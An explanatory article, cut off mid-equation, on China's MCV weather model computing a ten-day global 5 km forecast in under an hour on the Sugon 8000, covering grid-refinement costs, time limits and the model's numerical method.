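# The ten-day global weather forecast computed in under an hour on China's Sugon 8000 supercluster

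## The announcement, and how weather is forecast by computer

On 15 September 2026, at an event in Zhengzhou in central China, the China Meteorological Administration's Earth System Modeling and Prediction Center and the computer maker Sugon announced that a Chinese weather model had calculated a ten-day global forecast in under an hour. The China Meteorological Administration (CMA) is the national weather service, and its modelling centre develops the model, called MCV. MCV calculates the weather at grid points about 5 km apart. It ran on the Sugon 8000, a cluster in Zhengzhou of about 100,000 accelerator cards, which are processors that do many identical calculations at once. According to 赵 (2026), in *国家超算互联网发布气象领域重大应用成果*, an article in the newspaper China Science Daily, the forecast used only 3,840 of these Chinese-made cards, or just under 4% of the machine.

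Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the forecast in English on 18 September in *China's AI supercluster completes 10-day global forecast in under an hour* (2026). The forecast came from MCV, a physical model, though someone who saw only that title would probably conclude that an AI had made it. "AI supercluster" refers to the machine, whose cards can also train and run neural networks. The technology site IT Home (IT之家) briefly notes in *中国又一科技领域全球领先* (2026) that MCV forecasts the weather by numerically solving the physical equations of air motion. This method is called numerical weather prediction, and weather services relied on it for decades before anyone trained a neural network to forecast.

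The running time is a rounded figure. Sugon reports less than one hour in *世界级成果亮相！国产算力应用取得重大突破* (中科曙光, 2026), while 赵 writes in one place of "about" an hour. If the forecast took exactly one hour, the model would have run at 240 simulated days per day, the unit modellers usually use to compare speeds. The modelling centre estimates that the same forecast would take about 21 hours on ordinary processors.

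### From observations to a forecast

A forecast starts with measurements. *区域云可分辨天气预报模式分系统使用流程培训* (周, 2023), a set of training slides for a Chinese regional forecasting system, lists the usual sources: weather radar, balloons, automatic ground stations, wind profilers (instruments that measure the wind at different heights above them), sensors on airliners, lightning detectors and several families of satellites. A global system needs the same kinds of data from everywhere, and over the oceans most of the data has to come from satellites.

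Even so, most of the atmosphere goes unmeasured. Bu Jingde, Sugon's chief engineer for high-end computing, told the business news outlet Yicai that nobody can install enough instruments to record every temperature, humidity and rainfall value (郑, 2026, *极端天气频发，气象预报冲向“5公里分辨率”*). But the model needs a value at every point of its grid before it can start.

Data assimilation fills the gaps between new observations by combining them with a short forecast from a few hours earlier, which already has a value everywhere. Suppose the earlier forecast has 20 °C over a town and a thermometer there reads 22 °C. The new estimate will lie between the two, closer to whichever source usually has the smaller error, and the correction will also spread to nearby points that have no thermometer. *GRAPES区域同化分析系统运行介绍* (于, 2022), a set of slides from CMA's modelling centre, describes the steps in an older regional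 system. Separate programs first prepare the balloon and satellite data. The system then runs the assimilation, analyses clouds, prepares the model's input, and finally runs the forecast.

That older system uses a method called four-dimensional variational assimilation. The program searches for the starting state from which a run of the model best matches all the observations over a period of time, each compared with the model at the moment it was taken. This takes a lot of computing, because each attempt requires running a version of the model again. In 于's example, a system with 3 km grid spacing repeats the cycle every three hours, and each forecast supplies the first guess for the next assimilation.

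The model then calculates the forecast by carrying the starting state forward through the coming days. At regular intervals of simulated time, it saves wind, temperature, humidity and other variables for the whole globe. Other programs turn these numbers into products that forecasters can use. For example, the World Meteorological Centre Beijing publishes maps from CMA's current global model, CMA-GFS, showing sea-level pressure, precipitation, wind, humidity and the temperature two metres above the ground, among other variables. Each set of maps comes from a forecast that starts from the state of the atmosphere at midnight or noon UTC (universal time), and extends to 144 hours ahead.

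### What the hour covers

The announced hour covers the forecast calculation and probably little else. 中科曙光 (Sugon) uses the phrase "forecast calculation" and mentions no assimilation step. *我国又一科技领域全球领先！国产算力应用爆发* (三北, 2026) also omits assimilation from its list of what the engineers adapted for the accelerator cards. That list includes the parts of the model that calculate air motion, the parts that handle other physical processes, and interpolation (the conversion of values from one set of points to another). Gathering the observations, assimilating them and drawing the maps would take additional time.

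It is less clear whether the hour includes starting the model and writing out the results. 陶 (2026), in *国产算力赋能，我国气象数值预报业务化能力迈入第一梯队*, writes that the machine completes the "whole forecast" within an hour, but the phrase appears in a comparison with the 21-hour run, where it most naturally means all ten days. Neither that article nor Sugon's text breaks the hour down by step.

证券时报's *告别“重建设轻应用” 国产算力基础设施跑出世界级应用成果* reports that engineers cut the time for writing out 200 GB of forecast data from six minutes to ten seconds. It describes the 200 GB as the output of one round of forecasting. 陶 describes it as something the model has to write repeatedly during the run, which seems more plausible, because 200 GB is not much for ten days of global weather on so fine a grid. If the model wrote that amount once every six simulated hours, it would do so 40 times, which would have taken four hours at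 the old speed and would take under seven minutes at the new one. Leaving the writing time out of the reported run time would then understate the total by only those few minutes. With hourly output it would understate the total by 40 minutes, which would matter a good deal unless the model can write and calculate at the same time.

### Inside the forecast calculation

*地球系统数值模拟装置项目（地球系统模式数值模拟系统）大气环流模式分系统培训* (柴 and 张, 2022), a set of training slides for another Chinese atmosphere model, includes a diagram of the general layout. The model takes in starting conditions (surface pressure, wind and temperature) and outside influences such as the terrain, sea surface temperature and sunlight. Two blocks of code, the dynamical core and the parameterisations, then calculate how the air changes, and the model outputs the result. MCV has the same broad parts but solves the equations by its own method.

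*Grid spacing*, also called resolution, is the distance between neighbouring points at which the model calculates the weather. Bu explained its effect using the example of a 1,000 m peak west of Zhengzhou. A model with a spacing of 20 or 30 km averages the peak with the lower land around it and may end up with a 200 m hill. Air that in reality has to climb the mountain, cool and drop its rain then flows almost undisturbed across the model's version of Henan. At 5 km, the model retains much more of the mountain's height. It also retains more detail in the weather itself, and Xinhua gives the spiral structure of typhoons and the movement of fronts as examples.

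The Earth's surface is about 510 million square kilometres, so a grid of squares 5 km on a side would divide the air above it into roughly 20 million columns. Each column is split into many layers. The regional system that 周 describes has 61 layers, and a global 5 km grid with the same number would have more than 1.2 billion boxes.

The *time step* is the stretch of simulated time that the model advances in one round of calculation, with each round starting from the result of the last. Steps must be short because air in a strong jet stream, moving at 100 metres per second, crosses a 5 km box in 50 seconds, and a model with much longer steps can miscalculate where the air has moved. With an illustrative step of 30 seconds, a ten-day forecast would need 28,800 rounds, each covering the whole globe, and the computer would have to complete eight per second to finish in an hour.

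The *dynamical core* is the part of the model that solves the equations of air motion on the grid. If the pressure in one box is higher than in the box to its east, the core calculates how strongly this pushes the air eastwards, how the Earth's rotation bends the air's path, and how much heat and moisture the air carries. 陶 reports that Jiang Qingu, a senior engineer at the modelling centre, compared the core to a sports car's engine and the numerical method to the way the engine is built. MCV is named after its numerical method.

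Many processes that affect the weather are far too small for any such grid to represent. A raindrop is a few millimetres wide, while the grid box around it is 5 km wide. Models approximate the average effect of these processes with formulas called *parameterisations*. One formula uses the temperature and humidity of the whole box to estimate how much vapour condenses into cloud and how much of the cloud falls as rain. Others estimate the effects of turbulence near the ground or of sunlight passing through cloud. A finer grid doesn't remove the need for these formulas, since even a 1 km grid is far too coarse to represent single drops.

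An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, which forecasters use to judge uncertainty. The starting state is never exactly right, and small errors in it grow over time. If 15 of 50 forecasts show winds above 20 metres per second on a stretch of coast, the forecaster can give a 30% chance of such winds. The World Meteorological Centre Beijing shows maps from CMA's current ensemble of the probability of a typhoon and of winds above 10, 15 or 20 metres per second.

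The time announced in Zhengzhou, under an hour, is for one forecast. The Sugon 8000 has 100,000 cards, enough to run about 26 such forecasts at once if the machine did nothing else.

### Physical models and AI weather models

An AI weather model instead uses a neural network that has learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. It predicts the next state without solving the equations of air motion. OneScience-Sugon's *Pangu Weather*, a downloadable version of one well-known model of this type, learned from a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2025. Training takes a lot of computing, but a forecast afterwards takes very little. The network of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces a ten-day forecast in six-hour steps in about one minute, according to the forecast site WeatherOnline. The misreading of the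 headline therefore matters, because an hour on 3,840 cards would be slow for an AI weather model but is very fast for a physical model at 5 km.

China also has AI weather models. One of them, Fengqing, passed its operational review and went into service in October 2026, according to 东方财富网's *“风清”人工智能全球短中期集合天气预报系统V1.0投入运行* (2026). It is separate from MCV and comes from a different group of institutions, led by China's National Meteorological Centre.

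The two approaches can also be combined in one program. *An AI-Enhanced 1km-Resolution Seamless Global Weather and Climate Model* describes GRIST, another Chinese physical model, whose developers added AI to the part that handles small-scale physical processes. Such a model is still a physical model as long as its core solves the equations of motion. 郑 writes that MCV's physical simulation now uses AI too, but does not say that the September run did. It is therefore unclear whether the ten-day simulation used a neural network, but any it did use would have been a component of a physical model.

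### A test, so far

In September 2026 the 5 km forecast was a test, and CMA was not yet issuing it every day. According to 陶, the partners wanted to try out a kilometre-scale model on Chinese accelerator cards before operational use. The run met the time limit that weather services set for a global forecast. It also passed what the announcement calls a batch quality check, which means that the team assessed a whole set of forecasts rather than relying on a single good one.

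The time limit for the forecast is not entirely clear. In an interview, Jiang cited an American benchmark of 85 minutes and said that a forecasting service could accept two hours at most. The printed interview gives 85 minutes as the time to forecast a single day, which can hardly be right, since ten days would then take more than 14 hours. Jiang most likely meant 85 minutes for all ten days, or 8.5 minutes per forecast day. He also calculated how many ordinary processors a global 5 km forecast would need to finish in two hours, which is consistent with a limit on the whole forecast. If so, the Zhengzhou run, which took six minutes or less per forecast day, beat the 85-minute benchmark by at least 2.5 minutes per day.

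Local newspapers were more careful about the status of the result than some of the technology press. In *郑州算力再获重大应用成果*, 覃 (2026) wrote for Zhengzhou Daily that the result still needs continued testing in operational use before it can gradually become a public service. A global simulation at 3 km, which the team has also completed, is further from public use, and 中科曙光 describes work at such resolutions as being at the research stage. Bu described the gap between a test and a service in 河南日报's *气象领域国产算力重大应用成果在郑发布* (2026), saying that researchers in much of scientific computing can choose when to run their calculations, whereas a weather model is a production system that has to be stable, reliable and efficient.

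## Why a finer grid needs so much more computing

Halving the grid spacing of a weather model means a forecast takes about eight times as much computing. The model has four times as many columns of air, because the spacing halves in both horizontal directions, and it must take twice as many time steps to cover the same ten days. Doubling the number of vertical levels too raises the factor to 16. Jiang, the senior engineer at CMA's modelling centre, gave Zheng the same two figures for MCV.

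With a fixed number of levels, the work therefore grows as the cube of the refinement. GRAPES, the global model that preceded MCV, has a spacing of 12.5 km. A 5 km grid is 2.5 times finer, so it has 6.25 times as many columns and needs 2.5 times as many steps, or about 16 times the work. ECMWF, now at 9 km, would need about six times the work to reach 5 km. 陶 describes the field's progress from 500 km to 5 km. By the same rule, that hundredfold refinement has multiplied the work by a million, not counting any extra levels.

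### Why the steps have to get shorter

A model of this kind calculates the next value at a point from the current values at that point and its near neighbours. If the points are 5 km apart and a disturbance travels 8 km in one time step, the disturbance that should reach the point starts beyond the neighbours used in the formula, so the calculation misses it. The resulting error can grow with every step until the model produces absurd winds and crashes.

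Modellers call the resulting limit the Courant condition, after the mathematician Richard Courant:

$$C = \frac{u\,\Delta t}{\Delta x} \le C_{\max}$$

Here $u$ is the speed of the fastest signal, $\Delta t$ the time step and $\Delta x$ the width of a grid cell, so $C$ is the fraction of a cell that the signal crosses in one step. The limit $C_{\max}$ depends on the numerical method and is often around 1. If $\Delta x$ halves, $\Delta t$ must halve too.

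The fastest signal is usually sound, which travels at roughly 340 metres per second. Sound waves hardly matter for the weather, but the equations for a fine grid include them. In a jet stream of 100 metres per second, a sound wave travelling with the wind crosses 5 km in about 11 seconds, whereas the wind alone would take 50.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A nonhydrostatic atmospheric dynamical core on cubed sphere*, give the condition for a dynamical core that uses MCV's method:

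$$\frac{2N_h\,\Delta t}{\pi R}\,\max(u, v) \lesssim 0.45$$

Here $R$ is the Earth's radius, $N_h$ is the number of cells along a quarter of the equator, and $u$ and $v$ are the speeds in the two horizontal directions. Since $\pi R/2N_h$ is the width of one cell, this is the same formula with a limit of 0.45. A cell in this method spans two grid intervals, so with points 5 km apart it is 10 km wide, and a signal may travel up to 4.5 km per step.

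Chen and colleagues used a time step of 200 seconds in their tests with grid points one degree (about 111 km) apart, and changed the step in proportion to the spacing on other grids. The same proportion gives 9 seconds at 5 km. This fits the limit well if sound is the fastest signal, because sound carried by a strong jet stream travels about 4 km in 9 seconds.

The same limit would be much stricter in the vertical direction, where layers near the ground are only some tens of metres thick and the step would have to be shorter than one second. The core avoids this by solving for all the new values in a column together, so a signal can pass through many layers in one step. This takes more arithmetic per step, but then only the horizontal spacing limits the step's length. For the same reason, doubling the levels doubles the number of boxes without halving the step again, which is why Jiang's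 second figure is 16.

### The rule in measured runs

An American test from 2015 matched the cube rule almost exactly. A committee compared six dynamical cores on Edison, a supercomputer with about 130,000 processor cores, the separate calculating units on CPU chips. *NGGPS Level-1 Benchmarks and Software Evaluation* (Michalakes, Govett and colleagues, 2015) lists the timings. At a grid spacing of about 12 km, one candidate, FV3, took 43.4 seconds on 4,608 processor cores to simulate two hours of weather. At 3 km, it took 43.8 seconds on 73,728 processor cores to simulate half an hour. The finer run used 16 times as many processor cores for about the same time and simulated a quarter as much weather, so each simulated hour took about 64 times as much computing. The grid was four times finer, and four cubed is 64.

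In the same pair of runs, the extra steps are harder to deal with than the extra columns. A larger machine can share the columns among more processors, but the model must finish each step before starting the next, however many processors it has. As Michalakes and colleagues point out, adding processors can at best keep the time *per step* constant when a global model moves to a finer grid. The whole forecast still takes longer because it has more steps.

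More recently, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SD3*, ran the physical model of that name, from the Beijing company TianJi, on accelerator cards at grid spacings of 12 km and 1.5 km. A grid eight times finer should need 512 times the work, and their figures imply that the card time per simulated day rose about 460-fold.

Most of this increase came from having 64 times as many grid points. To separate the other causes, the team ran the 12 km grid with the short time step of the 1.5 km grid. On 384 cards, the short time step alone cut the speed from 1,492 to 245 simulated days per day, a factor of 6.1. The team then ran the 1.5 km grid on 64 times as many cards, so that each card had as many points as before. The speed fell another 16%, to 206, as the cards spent more of their time communicating.

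Refining the grid multiplied the computing by 6.1 instead of eight, probably because SD3 doesn't shorten all its time steps equally. The shortest went from 18.75 to 2.25 seconds, but the longest only from 225 to 90. Slow processes need less frequent updates, so modellers can save some computing there.

Some numerical methods loosen the limit on the time step. ECMWF's model, included in the 2015 test as a guest, traces air back to where it was at the start of the step, which allows the air to cross several cells in one step. At 12.5 km it ran with a step of 450 seconds, compared with 72 seconds for MPAS, an American candidate. It was also the fastest model in the test, though it used a simplified treatment of vertical motion that the American candidates did not. But it still needed a shorter step of 120 seconds at 3 km, so the cube rule roughly holds. Its method also requires communication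 between distant parts of the globe, and it gained less than the other models from very large numbers of processors.

### The time budget for one step

A 5 km grid has roughly 20 million columns, or about 5,300 for each of the 3,840 cards in the Zhengzhou run. The real number is probably somewhat higher, because the grid that Chen and colleagues describe has its nominal spacing along the equator and points closer together elsewhere. That would give about 24 million columns, or 6,250 per card.

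The published accounts of the run don't give the number of vertical levels. SD3 has 91, and the models in the 2015 test had between 127 and 137. If the run used 91 levels, each card would handle nearly half a million boxes across its 5,300 columns.

The time step is also unpublished. With the illustrative step of 30 seconds, the computer would have 0.125 seconds to calculate each step. Some models could use a step that long. MPAS used 72 seconds at 12 km and 18 seconds at 3 km, or 6 seconds per kilometre of grid spacing, which gives 30 seconds at 5 km. It handles sound separately, in smaller steps within the main one. For MCV, the 9 seconds implied by the 2022 tests is a better guess. Ten days would then take 96,000 steps, and the computer would have less than 0.04 seconds for each. CMA may have changed the method since 2022, so the real step could well be longer.

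In those few hundredths of a second, a card has to update its half a million boxes and exchange values with the cards that hold the neighbouring patches of the globe. This exchange makes it hard to speed up the forecast by adding cards. With fewer columns per card, each card finishes its arithmetic sooner, but the exchange takes up a larger share of the step. When Liang and colleagues used eight times as many cards on the 1.5 km grid, going from 3,072 to 24,576, SD3 ran only 3.1 times faster. Xinhua's account of the MCV run mentions the same difficulty.

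### Why forecast centres set a time limit

A forecast becomes less useful the longer it takes to compute. ECMWF's *Minutes matter* gives the example of a slow-moving rain system building over a river catchment, when emergency managers have to decide quickly about warnings and evacuations. The schedule also limits computing time, because CMA starts a new global forecast every 12 hours. A computer that needed 21 hours for each would still be working on one when the next was due.

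The calculation can't use all of the time between two forecasts either. In ECMWF's delivery schedule for May 2026, the first output of the midnight ensemble arrives at 06:40, another forecast day follows every four minutes, and day ten arrives at 07:20. The centre needs part of the time before 06:40 to collect and assimilate observations. Users evidently expect all ten days within 40 minutes of the first output, although the schedule doesn't measure computing speed.

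The American standard is a little looser. The test plan for the 2015 comparison required 8.5 minutes per forecast day, which supports reading Jiang's 85 minutes as the time for all ten days. In the usual unit, that is about 169 simulated days per day of running time, compared with about 240 for the Zhengzhou run. The comparison is approximate because the 2015 benchmark excluded the time for starting the model and writing results, which the Zhengzhou run's hour may include.

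All five American candidates met the speed requirement at a grid spacing of about 13 km, the fastest needing about 3,800 processor cores and the slowest about 36,000. None met it at 3 km. The committee assumed that the dynamical core would take half of a full model's running time, so the core alone had to run 340 times faster than real time. The fastest candidate at 3 km reached 128 times, on nearly 100,000 processor cores.

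### The estimate of 100,000 CPUs

Jiang told Zheng that completing a global 5 km forecast in two hours would need nearly 100,000 CPUs, which would be very hard to arrange in daily operation. Jiang seems more likely to have been counting cores, as modellers often do, than processor chips, which each contain dozens of cores.

The 2015 timings allow a rough check. FV3, in double precision on 110,592 processor cores, took 30.3 seconds to simulate half an hour at 3 km. The cube rule reduces this to about 6.5 seconds at 5 km, and doubling that to allow for the parameterisations gives 13 seconds. Ten days would take about 105 minutes. So a comparable model needed roughly 100,000 *cores* for this job, on chips that are now more than a decade old. MCV may need more arithmetic per point than FV3, but hardly dozens of times more.

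The Zhengzhou run also suggests that the units are cores rather than complete CPUs. If 100,000 units take two hours, then 200,000 would take one, and each of the 3,840 cards did the work of about 52 units. One card could plausibly replace 52 cores, which is fewer than the 64 on each CPU of the machine that Liang and colleagues used, but it is much less plausible that one card could replace 52 complete CPUs.

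On this reading, Jiang's estimate amounts to about 1,600 CPUs with 64 cores each. That is still a large machine to reserve for two hours twice a day, and a 3 km grid would need 4.6 times as much work. But it is feasible, so the case for accelerator cards rests mainly on cost and practicality.

The estimate also helps to interpret the 21 hours that the same forecast would take on CMA's ordinary processors. If 100,000 cores are enough to finish it in two hours, which is 10.5 times as fast, the 21-hour figure probably refers to no more than about 9,500 cores. By the cube rule, those cores could run MCV at 12.5 km in about 80 minutes, as one would expect of a system sized for forecasts at today's spacing. The improvement from 21 hours to one is therefore a comparison between 3,840 cards and a fairly modest number of CPU cores, and it doesn't mean that one card is 21 times as fast as one CPU.

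## How the MCV model calculates the atmosphere

CMA wrote a new model rather than trying to run its existing global model, GRAPES, on a 5 km grid. GRAPES is awkward to run on a very large computer because of its dynamical core, particularly its grid and the way it steps forward in time. CMA was still improving GRAPES in 2021, but the changes were to parameterisations rather than the core. *CMA upgrades global numerical weather prediction GRAPES_GFS Model*, a notice from the World Meteorological Organization, describes a version that went into service that April with changes to methane oxidation, the land surface and moist processes.

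### Why CMA is replacing GRAPES

GRAPES uses a latitude-longitude grid with the same number of points on every circle of latitude, so the points crowd together towards the poles. A 5 km grid of this kind would have 8,000 points around the equator. The circle 5 km from the pole is only 31 km long, so its 8,000 points would be 4 m apart. Sound crosses 4 m in about a hundredth of a second, so under the Courant condition a simple scheme would need tens of millions of steps for a ten-day forecast. The grid would also have 32 million columns, compared with about 20 million if they were evenly spread, and the extra columns would bring little benefit.

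GRAPES avoids the tiny time steps with a *semi-implicit semi-Lagrangian* scheme. The semi-Lagrangian part traces air backwards, as ECMWF's model does, which allows long steps. The semi-implicit part handles sound and other fast waves by solving for all the new pressures together, using an equation that links each point to its neighbours and, through them, to every other point on the globe.

*Review on development of a scalable high-order nonhydrostatic multi-moment constrained finite volume* (2020), the main technical account of MCV's method, begins with the drawbacks of this design. A solver for a global equation usually improves a first guess over many rounds, and most solvers need a sum over the whole globe in each round. With thousands of cards, every card must therefore wait for the slowest one many times in a single time step.

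The other drawback is that the total mass can drift. In a traditional semi-Lagrangian scheme, each grid point takes its new value from the place its air came from, independently of the other points, so some air may be counted twice and some not at all. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *A Positivity-preserving Conservative Semi-Lagrangian Multi-moment Global Transport Model on the Cubed Sphere*, regard this as a serious shortcoming. A model can restore the total by making a small correction everywhere, but that needs another global sum and doesn't put the mass back where it went missing.

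Other weather services have also moved away from latitude-longitude grids. According to *A regional implementation of a mixed finite-element, semi-implicit dynamical core* (2025), the British Met Office developed its new core, GungHo, on a different grid because the poles limited how well the old core ran on large machines. GungHo is still semi-implicit, as the title indicates, so the Met Office evidently considers a global solve acceptable. CMA chose to eliminate both the grid's poles and the global solve.

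### Three values in each cell

MCV stands for "multi-moment constrained finite volume". Henan Daily (河南日报) gives the model's full Chinese name, which translates roughly as "original high-accuracy scalable multi-moment atmospheric model".

A *finite volume* method divides the air into cells and tracks what crosses the boundaries between neighboring cells. An ordinary finite volume method stores only the average of each quantity in each cell. The average doesn't show how the quantity varies inside the cell, so an accurate scheme has to compare the averages of several cells in a row. A *moment*, in this field, is any number that describes a quantity within a cell, such as its average or its value at a particular point. MCV stores point values and uses the cell average to constrain them.

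The third-order version in the 2020 review is easiest to follow in one dimension. It solves a conservation law:

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = 0$$

Here $q$ could be the amount of water vapour per kilometre along a line, and $f$ is the flux, the amount passing a point each second. If the wind carries the vapour at speed $u$, then $f = uq$. The equation means that the amount of vapour in any stretch of the line changes only by what flows in or out at its ends.

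Each cell has width $\Delta x$ and three points, at its left edge, middle and right edge, with values $q_L$, $q_M$ and $q_R$. Exactly one parabola passes through the three values, and its average over the cell is

$$\bar q = \frac{q_L + 4q_M + q_R}{6}$$

The model knows how this average must change, because it depends only on the fluxes at the two edges:

$$\frac{d\bar q}{dt} = -\frac{f_R - f_L}{\Delta x}$$

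It also knows how the edge values must change. By the conservation law, each falls at a rate equal to the slope of the flux there, $f'_L$ or $f'_R$. The rate for the middle point then follows, since it has to be consistent with the average and the two edges:

$$\frac{dq_M}{dt} = -\frac{3}{2\,\Delta x}\,(f_R - f_L) + \frac{1}{4}\,(f'_L + f'_R)$$

The slopes at the edges need some care. Neighbouring cells share the point on their common edge, so they agree on its value, but each has its own parabola, and the two parabolas can meet at an angle. The model picks a single slope with a *Riemann solver*, a formula for what happens where two different states of a fluid meet. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Development of a scalable high-order conservative nonhydrostatic model*, a set of slides from an ECMWF seminar, mention the local Lax–Friedrichs formula as one of the simple options. Applied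 to the slope, it is

$$f' = \frac{1}{2}\left[f'_- + f'_+ - a\,(q'_+ - q'_-)\right]$$

The minus sign marks slopes from the cell on the left and the plus sign those from the cell on the right, while $a$ is the speed of the fastest signal. If a wind from the left only carries the vapour along, $a$ equals $u$ and the formula reduces to $uq'_-$, which uses only the slope on the upwind side, because the air about to reach the edge comes from there.

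All these formulas give rates of change. To turn them into new values, MCV uses a *Runge–Kutta* scheme, which calculates the rates several times within one time step and combines the results. With $L(q)$ for the rates and $\Delta t$ for the time step, a widely used third-order version is

$$q^{(1)} = q + \Delta t\,L(q)$$

$$q^{(2)} = \tfrac{3}{4}\,q + \tfrac{1}{4}\left[q^{(1)} + \Delta t\,L(q^{(1)})\right]$$

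$$q^{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,q + \tfrac{2}{3}\left[q^{(2)} + \Delta t\,L(q^{(2)})\right]$$

In order, then, the computer does the following:

1. Fit a parabola to the three values in every cell and calculate its slope at both edges.
2. At every edge, combine the slopes from the two adjoining cells with the Riemann solver.
3. Calculate the flux at every edge from the shared value there.
4. Calculate the rates of change at the edge points and the middle points.
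5. Calculate the first set of intermediate values with the Runge–Kutta formula.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 4 from those values for the second set, and once more for the values at the end of the time step.

### A worked example

In an example cell from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$, $q = x^2$ and the wind carries $q$ to the right at speed 1, so $f = q$. The edge values are 0 and 1, and the cell average is 1/3. Solving the cell-average formula for the middle value gives $\tfrac{3}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{4}(0 + 1) = 0.25$, which matches the exact value, $0.5^2$.

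The flux is 0 at the left edge and 1 at the right. If the neighbouring cells continue the same curve, the slopes at the edges are 0 and 2. The middle value therefore changes at a rate of

$$-\tfrac{3}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0 + 2) = -1.5 + 0.5 = -1$$

The exact rate is minus the slope of $x^2$ at 0.5, which is also $-1$.

Over a time step of 0.1, the whole curve should move 0.1 to the right, so the value at the middle point should become $0.4^2 = 0.16$. Applying the first rate for the whole step gives 0.15, which is too low because the rate changes during the step. The Runge–Kutta scheme uses 0.15 as its first intermediate value, then calculates a second of 0.205 and a final value of exactly 0.16.

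The scheme is exact in this case because the curve is a parabola. Real weather doesn't follow parabolas, so the error depends on the grid spacing. Halving the spacing cuts the error to about an eighth with a third-order scheme and about a sixteenth with a fourth-order one. Li and colleagues show a test of a fourth-order variant in which going from 40 cells to 320 cut the error about 3,300-fold, close to the theoretical 4,096, whereas a first-order scheme would cut it only eightfold.

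These figures hold only for smooth fields. No scheme converges that fast at a sharp front or the edge of a cloud, and a higher order doesn't reduce errors in the parameterisations. So halving the grid spacing in a fourth-order core doesn't make the rain forecast sixteen times better.

### Mass and near neighbours

The example also shows why the method conserves mass. The cell loses 1 unit per second through its right edge and gains nothing at its left, so its average should fall at a rate of 1. The three points change at rates of 0, $-1$ and $-2$, and the average formula gives $(0 - 4 - 2)/6 = -1$. The formula for the middle point ensures that these two results always match.

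The model calculates the flux through the edge between two cells from a value both cells share, so whatever leaves one cell through its right edge enters the next. Each flux is therefore subtracted from one cell and added to another. This keeps the global total constant without the model having to compute a global sum, apart from rounding in the last digits.

The calculation in each cell also needs very little data from other cells. The cell's own three values give the parabola, and the Riemann solver needs one slope from the cell on each side. In two dimensions, each cell has nine points in a three-by-three pattern, and the model applies the one-dimensional scheme along each row and column. Neighbouring cells share the points on their edges, so there are four points per cell on average.

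On the Sugon 8000, this limits how much data the cards have to exchange. If a card holds about 6,250 columns in a square patch, each side is about 79 points long. A border one cell deep around the patch contains roughly 630 columns, or a tenth of what the card holds. Modellers call swapping these borders a *halo exchange*. A scheme that reached twice as far would need a border about twice as wide. Even so, the cards have to swap borders at least once in each of the three Runge–Kutta rounds of each time step. With the 9-second step estimated earlier, that means at least 288,000 exchanges during the forecast, or 80 per second if it takes an hour.

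Li and colleagues cite a 2017 scaling test that supports the design, though only for a much simpler model. That model solved the shallow-water equations, which treat the atmosphere as a single layer of fluid, on a machine with an earlier type of accelerator. Increasing the number of processor cores about sevenfold, from 3,726 to 26,496, made it run about six times as fast, which is 86.7% of the ideal speed-up. A complete weather model exchanges much more data and does more arithmetic between exchanges, so the same figure can't be assumed to apply to MCV.

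### Keeping water vapour above zero

Parabolas can produce impossible values where a quantity changes abruptly. Suppose the humidity is 1 at the left edge of a cell and 0 at the right, with an average of 0.2. The only parabola that matches these three values falls to about $-0.09$ near the right edge. Humidity cannot be negative, and a negative value may make the formulas for clouds and rain produce meaningless results.

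Tang and colleagues solve this for tracers, the substances the wind carries, with a different curve, one polynomial divided by another. In the example, such a curve has the same edge values and average but falls steadily from 1 to 0. Their scheme finds the new point values by tracing air backwards, as GRAPES does, but updates the cell averages from the fluxes through the edges. It can therefore take long time steps and still conserve mass.

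The curve can still dip below zero if both edge values are higher than the average. Tang and colleagues therefore replace it with a flat line when the average is less than a thousandth of the maximum and below both edge values. They also reset any negative point value to zero, which doesn't create any mass because only the cell averages count towards the total.

This is one of several possible treatments for MCV. Li and colleagues list five options for transporting tracers, including versions that keep the parabola-like curve and limit its slope near abrupt changes, but they don't choose one for the forecast model.

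### A cube in place of the poles

The MCV prototypes use a *cubed-sphere* grid, which covers the globe without crowding the points. The grid starts as a cube inside the Earth, with grid lines on each of its six faces. Projecting these lines from the Earth's centre onto the surface turns each face into a curved square covering a sixth of the globe. The MCV version spaces the lines at equal angles, measured from the centre, from −45° to 45° in both directions.

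The cells are almost equal in size. On a grid with a nominal spacing of 5 km, the closest neighbouring points are about 3.5 km apart, near the middle of a cube edge. On the latitude-longitude grid the minimum was 4 *metres*. Chen and Li (2024), in *ExoCubed*, built a model for the atmospheres of other planets on the same type of grid for the same reason. American forecasters have used a cubed sphere since 2019, when FV3, the core from the 2015 comparison, replaced the core of the national global model, according to *Analysis of finite-volume transport schemes on cubed-sphere grids*.

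The grid's drawback is that its lines change direction abruptly along the cube's twelve edges. MCV adds *ghost cells* just beyond the edge of each face to hold values from the neighbouring face. For temperature or pressure, the model averages the values from the two sides. For wind, it must also account for direction, because the grid lines run in different directions on each face. If the model handles the edges poorly, the cube's outline can appear in the forecast errors, a defect modellers call grid imprinting.

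Chen and colleagues argue that the compact method helps here, since a calculation that uses only one or two cells reaches less far across the kink. Before building the three-dimensional core, the group tried its shallow-water model on the cubed sphere and two other grids. The Yin-Yang grid has two overlapping pieces that fit together like the cover of a tennis ball. Both pieces calculate values for the same air in the overlap, so the model needs a complicated correction to conserve mass. The cubed sphere doesn't need this correction because it has no overlap. The third grid, made mostly of hexagons, has no cube edges, but its cells don't form the rows and columns that suit the one-dimensional scheme.

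### Rising air and the vertical direction

MCV is a *non-hydrostatic* model, so it calculates the air's vertical acceleration. Many coarser models assume that pressure and gravity always balance vertically. This assumption works well for weather systems hundreds of kilometres across, but not for a thunderstorm, where air accelerates upwards over a few kilometres.

Leaving out moisture, mountains and the curvature of the Earth, three of the equations are:

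$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot(\rho\mathbf{v}) = 0$$

$$\frac{\partial (\rho\theta)}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot(\rho\theta\,\mathbf{v}) = 0$$

$$\frac{\partial (\rho w)}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot(\rho w\,\mathbf{v}) = -\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} - \rho g$$

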